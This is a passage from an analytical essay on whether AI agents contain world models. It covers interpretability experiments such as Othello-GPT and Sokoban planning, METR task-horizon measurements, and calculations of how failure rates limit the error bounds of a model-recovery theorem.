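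The two kinds of knowledge should give different predictions if something disturbs the planet. After a collision, the old ellipse no longer predicts the planet's path, but the force and two new positions are enough to continue the simulation. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to perform better on unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. All their planets also orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position, whereas the masses varied in the data of Vafa and colleagues.

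### Good routes and identical pictures

Keyon Vafa and co-authors found a similar mismatch a year earlier in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes, but the street map implied by their outputs included streets that do not exist. When the researchers forced detours, the network trained on shortest routes succeeded much less often. A network trained on random walks handled detours much better, presumably because its training data covered travel away from the usual routes.

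The difference between output and structure is clearer in an even narrower task, drawing a single picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw almost the same picture. Some had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting, and others had learned the finished picture by gradient descent. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth, while changes to its trained counterpart mostly distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to parts of the skull. Both networks had almost no error left to remove, so better performance could not have distinguished them.

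### Othello boards and Sokoban plans

Other experiments have found structure inside a network and shown that the network uses it. The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When the team changed this activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

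The intervention matters because a probe alone can mislead, since a flexible enough probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. Changing the representation and observing the network's response shows that later parts of the network depend on it. Richens and colleagues warn that such reasoning can be circular, because expecting the network to respond consistently amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This objection is fair when consistency is assumed, but Li and colleagues measured it.

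Othello-GPT has a world model only in the weaker sense, a representation of the current state. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that how well probes work depends on whether one labels the pieces as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others concluded that the network worked out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each cover some situations.

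Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello networks on games from a set of 20 million and tested whether the networks relied on the board when learning a new task. They gave every board a random label, trained each network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. They ran the same test on a much simpler task, in which a walker moves left and right along a line of five positions. Both scores in the table run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

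| Task for the transformer | Earlier training | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions | None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line of five positions | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | None | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Predicting moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict Othello moves left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves. They tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same moves, and predicting the next legal move directly rewards a network only for distinguishing boards that allow different moves. Networks with better scores also learned new tasks about the board more accurately, such as deciding which player had more pieces.

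The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can depend on a representation of the board to predict moves without relying on it when trained for another purpose. Architecture also matters. On the five-position line, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. An LSTM has to carry information from earlier inputs forward in its memory, whereas a transformer can access the whole sequence at each step.

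The evidence for planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game without a built-in model or planner. Using probes on the network's activity, they could tell which way the agent would later move from each square or push a box across it. The network formed these plans before acting and improved them when it had extra time to compute. When the team inserted a different plan into the network's activity, the agent often carried it out.

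This goes further than any of the theorems, since the experiment examines a planning process and shows that the agent's actions depend on it. It also shows that an imperfect network trained on a single game can have such a process, but it gives no reason to expect that every network with the same success rate would plan. In Sokoban, a hasty move can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning is useful, and this network's architecture suits planning because it repeats the same computation several times per step.

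For language models, the comparable evidence is less complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT as evidence that predicting the next token can produce representations of the world. It adds that language models get better at predicting the consequences of actions when developers also train them on records of actions and their results. Ordinary text therefore seems to leave gaps in what these models learn about the effects of actions. The improvement does not show how a model uses its predictions when it chooses what to do.

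### Whether the failures count against the theorems

None of the negative results contradicts a theorem. The orbit network takes no actions, and the Othello networks only predict legal moves, so theorems about agents that pursue goals do not apply to them. The picture-drawing networks have only one output to get right. The taxi network comes closest to the theorems because it has to reach many destinations, but it was trained on efficient routes, and performing well on those does not imply that it can navigate after a detour.

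Another difference is that a recovery theorem concludes that behaviour determines the state, whereas the tests check whether a network uses the state when it learns a new task. Suppose a network perfectly predicts the legal moves of the walker on the line for every possible sequence. An observer could find the walker's position by adding left moves to the sequence until the network treats another one as illegal. If the network allows exactly two left moves, the walker was at position 3. The network's behaviour therefore determines the position, even if the network ignores the position when it learns a new task.

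If a theorem is consistent with every one of these failures, one may wonder whether it predicts anything. It does predict something about agents whose recovered model is wrong. Rearranging Theorem 1 shows that if a recovered probability is off by ε, then on some goal of depth at most n the agent must have a failure rate of at least

$$\delta\;\ge\;1-\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For p = 0.5, an error of 0.1 and a depth of 501, this is 0.9. So the agent achieves at most a tenth of the best possible success rate on at least one goal up to that depth. Experimenters could look for such a goal, starting with the diagnostic goals about the transition in question.

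The taxi network is an informal example of the same idea. Its implied map was wrong, and forced detours exposed failures that did not appear on ordinary trips. But the formula does not guarantee that the failure will occur on a goal anyone cares about. A robot with a poor estimate of how often a door opens might lose a bet about how often it will open in 250 attempts and still deliver every parcel. This is a weakness when predicting how a network will behave in ordinary use, and a tighter bound would only partly remove it.

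A direct test would need a neural network that chooses actions, a measured failure rate on the diagnostic goals, and a model recovered from those actions alone. Experimenters could then check whether the error stays within the bound and what happens when they change the goals or the environment. Each experiment so far lacks part of this. Richens and colleagues and Lu and colleagues recovered models from actions, but their agents were planners with explicit models. Letcher and colleagues used model-free networks but read the Q-values, and Yamin and colleagues trained a decoder on internal network activity.

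## Whether current AI systems meet the premises

The agents in these experiments were small, and most ran in grids or toy simulations. People worry more about language-model agents, which can run commands, browse the web and write code. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues applies to such an agent only if the agent's failure rate stays below some limit on every goal the proof uses, including goals many steps deep. Published evaluations by developers and outside testers measure something related but different.

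### Success on longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives an agent over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

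Both figures are averages over tasks, and performance varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a better agent could do the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, then GPT-5's worst-case failure rate is 1 and Theorem 1 provides no guarantee for it.

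However, an agent that "always failed" a task may still have a failure rate below 1. METR now launches six runs per task, which is too few to distinguish a failure rate of 0.8 from 1, because an agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time. If somebody else can reliably do the task, a failure rate of 0.8 would be enough for a guarantee at sufficient depth.

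The test is also too easy to measure the strongest models well, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the rate of growth hardly depends on the method, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

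*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work requires judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

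The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published from its own researchers' work. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The averages also cover very different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

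Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam lists the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would also matter for the theorems, because δ measures only the shortfall from the best achievable performance. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible and an optimal agent would always succeed at the rest, a success rate of 46% would mean an average failure rate of about 0.43 on the possible tasks, rather than 0.54. But impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain most of a 33-fold gap, so a failure rate measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to the same system's failure rate elsewhere.

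### Why human hours are not goal depth

METR uses human time to measure a task's difficulty, so a horizon of 12 hours does not necessarily show great depth. METR does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could share the work, but solving them all in order, as a single goal, has a depth of at least 1,000 in the framework of Richens and colleagues. Proving one hard theorem might take a mathematician a year, but that goal has a depth of 1 if its only sub-goal is a finished proof.

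The diagnostic goals are deep but easy to carry out. Pushing the sticky door 2,500 times gives a goal of depth 5,001. At five seconds a push, a person would finish in about three and a half hours and would need only patience. The difficult part is the opening bet, and a 12-hour software task does not necessarily test anything like it.

The time a task takes a person does not track the number of steps an agent takes. METR finds that agents usually take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write code in one go. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. If every minute of human work carried a 1% risk of failure, an agent would succeed at 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 74% of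 30-minute tasks.

### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The idea of a fixed risk per minute comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's early data fit a simple model. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. One explanation is that a task consists of many steps and failing at any of them ruins the whole attempt.

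Hamilton (2026) tested this with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

With $k=1$ the risk per minute is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimated $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Ord therefore gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. This changes the 80% horizon calculated from the 50% horizon.

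| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant risk | 80% horizon, Weibull with k = 0.6 | 80% horizon, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 44 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 54 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 232 min | 109 min | 70 min |

The constant rate overestimates success on short tasks in all three cases. But METR's figures also come from a fitted curve, and Hamilton objects that this curve's predicted error rate falls toward zero too quickly on easy tasks, where even the best systems sometimes fail at random.

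The curves differ far more at high reliability, which a long chain of steps depends on. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, and the Weibull curve gives 37 seconds. Ord points out that the data are not enough to tell whether the Weibull curve or METR's is right, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

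An agent's measured risk of failure per minute can fall even if the agent doesn't become steadier as it works. Suppose it fails at 5% of steps in one kind of task and 0.1% in another, and tasks are split evenly between the two. The average risk at the first step is about 2.6%. After 100 steps, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are at the easier kind, so the average risk has dropped to 0.13%, although the risk within each task never changed. GPT-5 always completes some tasks and never completes others, which suggests a mixture like this. If so, the pooled curve is weak evidence of the failure rate on the harder kind, which a worst-case guarantee depends on.

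### What compounding failures would do to the bound

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose an agent loses a fixed share $q$ of the best achievable success rate at every sub-goal. Its relative success at depth $n$ is then $1-\delta=(1-q)^n$, and putting this into the bound of Theorem 1 gives

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-q)^n}}.$$

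As the depth $n$ increases, the first factor in the denominator grows and the second shrinks. Their product peaks near $n=1/q$, so the guarantee gets worse beyond that depth. The table shows the permitted error for a transition with p = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ at q = 0.01 | Error bound at q = 0.01 | Failure rate δ at q = 0.001 | Error bound at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
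| 101 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 501 | 0.993 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 1,001 | 0.99996 | vacuous | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 5,001 | essentially 1 | vacuous | 0.993 | 0.12 |

Even if an observer stops at the most favourable depth, the error bound is about 0.12 for q = 0.01 and 0.04 for q = 0.001. This minimum is roughly $1.17\sqrt{q}$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires the agent to lose no more than one part in 13,600 per sub-goal. Using Hoeffding's inequality lowers the two minimums only slightly, to about 0.10 and 0.03.

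Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the relevant theorem is often the one in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which requires a failure rate δ below ½. At q = 0.01, δ passes ½ after depth 68, and the guarantee no longer applies. Before that, the error bound is lowest near depth 50, at about 0.28, which is only a little better than guessing 0.5 for every probability.

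### Retries, checks and scripts

In ordinary work, an agent can often notice and correct its mistakes. If it catches 90% of its errors and can redo those steps, a loss of 1% per sub-goal becomes about 0.1%, and the floor falls from 0.12 to 0.04. Running the tests after each change to a program has roughly this effect.

Repeating the whole task helps less when the same tasks fail every time. If the mixed third of tasks in GPT-5's pattern succeeds half the time, one attempt at each task gives an overall success rate of 50%. Three attempts, with a reliable check on the result, raise this to 62.5%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. Retrying also works only if mistakes are reversible, as the theorem assumes, but an agent on the live internet can send an email that it cannot take back.

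The diagnostic goals are unusually forgiving because they have no deadline, so a robot that has pressed its button can lower its chances only by stopping too soon. Real agents sometimes stop too soon because they run out of time or tokens (METR limits both) or wrongly conclude that they have finished. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping after each sub-goal would match the calculation above.

A coding agent could avoid even this by writing a short script that keeps pushing the door. It would then make the same few decisions at depth 5,001 as at depth 51. If its failure rate were 0.05 on every diagnostic goal, however deep, the bound for randomising agents would be about 0.013 with 2,500 attempts and p = 0.5. So the compounding calculation probably describes long, open-ended work better than it describes the goals the proof uses. On those goals, a competent programmer would be limited by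 the quality of its bets.

### Two readings of the progress

On an optimistic reading, deployed systems are moving toward the premises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company's agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In METR's original plot, the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months. If each doubling halved the loss per sub-goal, the floor for an agent that now loses 1% would fall from 0.12 to 0.01 in a little over two years. Hamilton's results give some support to uniform improvement, since newer models have a lower risk of failure at all task lengths while $k$ has stayed much the same.

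On a sceptical reading, none of these figures is a failure rate on the goals the theorem requires. An agent may complete longer software tasks because it writes better code, without estimating any transition probability more accurately. Current agents may also already do well on the diagnostic goals for a familiar environment, with software benchmarks understating their ability. The published success rates are compatible with both possibilities. They show that agents are getting better at sustained work, which removes one obstacle to meeting the premises, but they do not measure δ on the required goals.

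### Asking a language model to bet

A small recovery trial with a language-model agent would be fairly easy to set up. Suppose a software project has an unreliable test that passes with probability p. The agent writes "A" or "B" in a file and then runs the test 25 times. It succeeds with "A" if the test passes at most k times, and with "B" if the test passes more than k times. The evaluator needs only the letter to recover p.

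The evaluator can find the right one of the 26 possible switching points with five questions, by halving the range with each one. The model may answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluator might need to ask each question 20 times, which makes 100 short answers for one probability. Bets on 2,500 runs would need only 240 answers per probability, so the total number of answers depends mainly on the number of transitions.

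| What the evaluator wants to recover, with bets on 25 runs | Transition probabilities | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One unreliable test | 1 | 100 |
| An environment with 20 states and 5 actions | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| An environment with 30 on-off settings and 5 actions | About 6 × 10¹⁸ | About 6 × 10²⁰ |

This method therefore cannot produce a complete model of even a modest piece of software, but an evaluator could check selected transitions.

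Measuring the failure rate takes more work because the agent then has to carry out the goals. With 300 trials for each of the 26 bets, one unreliable test requires 7,800 runs. A complete METR evaluation requires about 1,000, though each run in this test would be much simpler. The evaluator could set p in advance and calculate the best achievable success rate exactly.

The agent would also need some experience of the test before betting, because the theorem compares it with a policy that already has the right bets built in. If the agent keeps a log of earlier runs, its bets may be accurate only because it can count the passes in the log. Theorem 1 would still apply, but to find out what the network's weights contain, the evaluator would have to remove the log and have the agent bet again.
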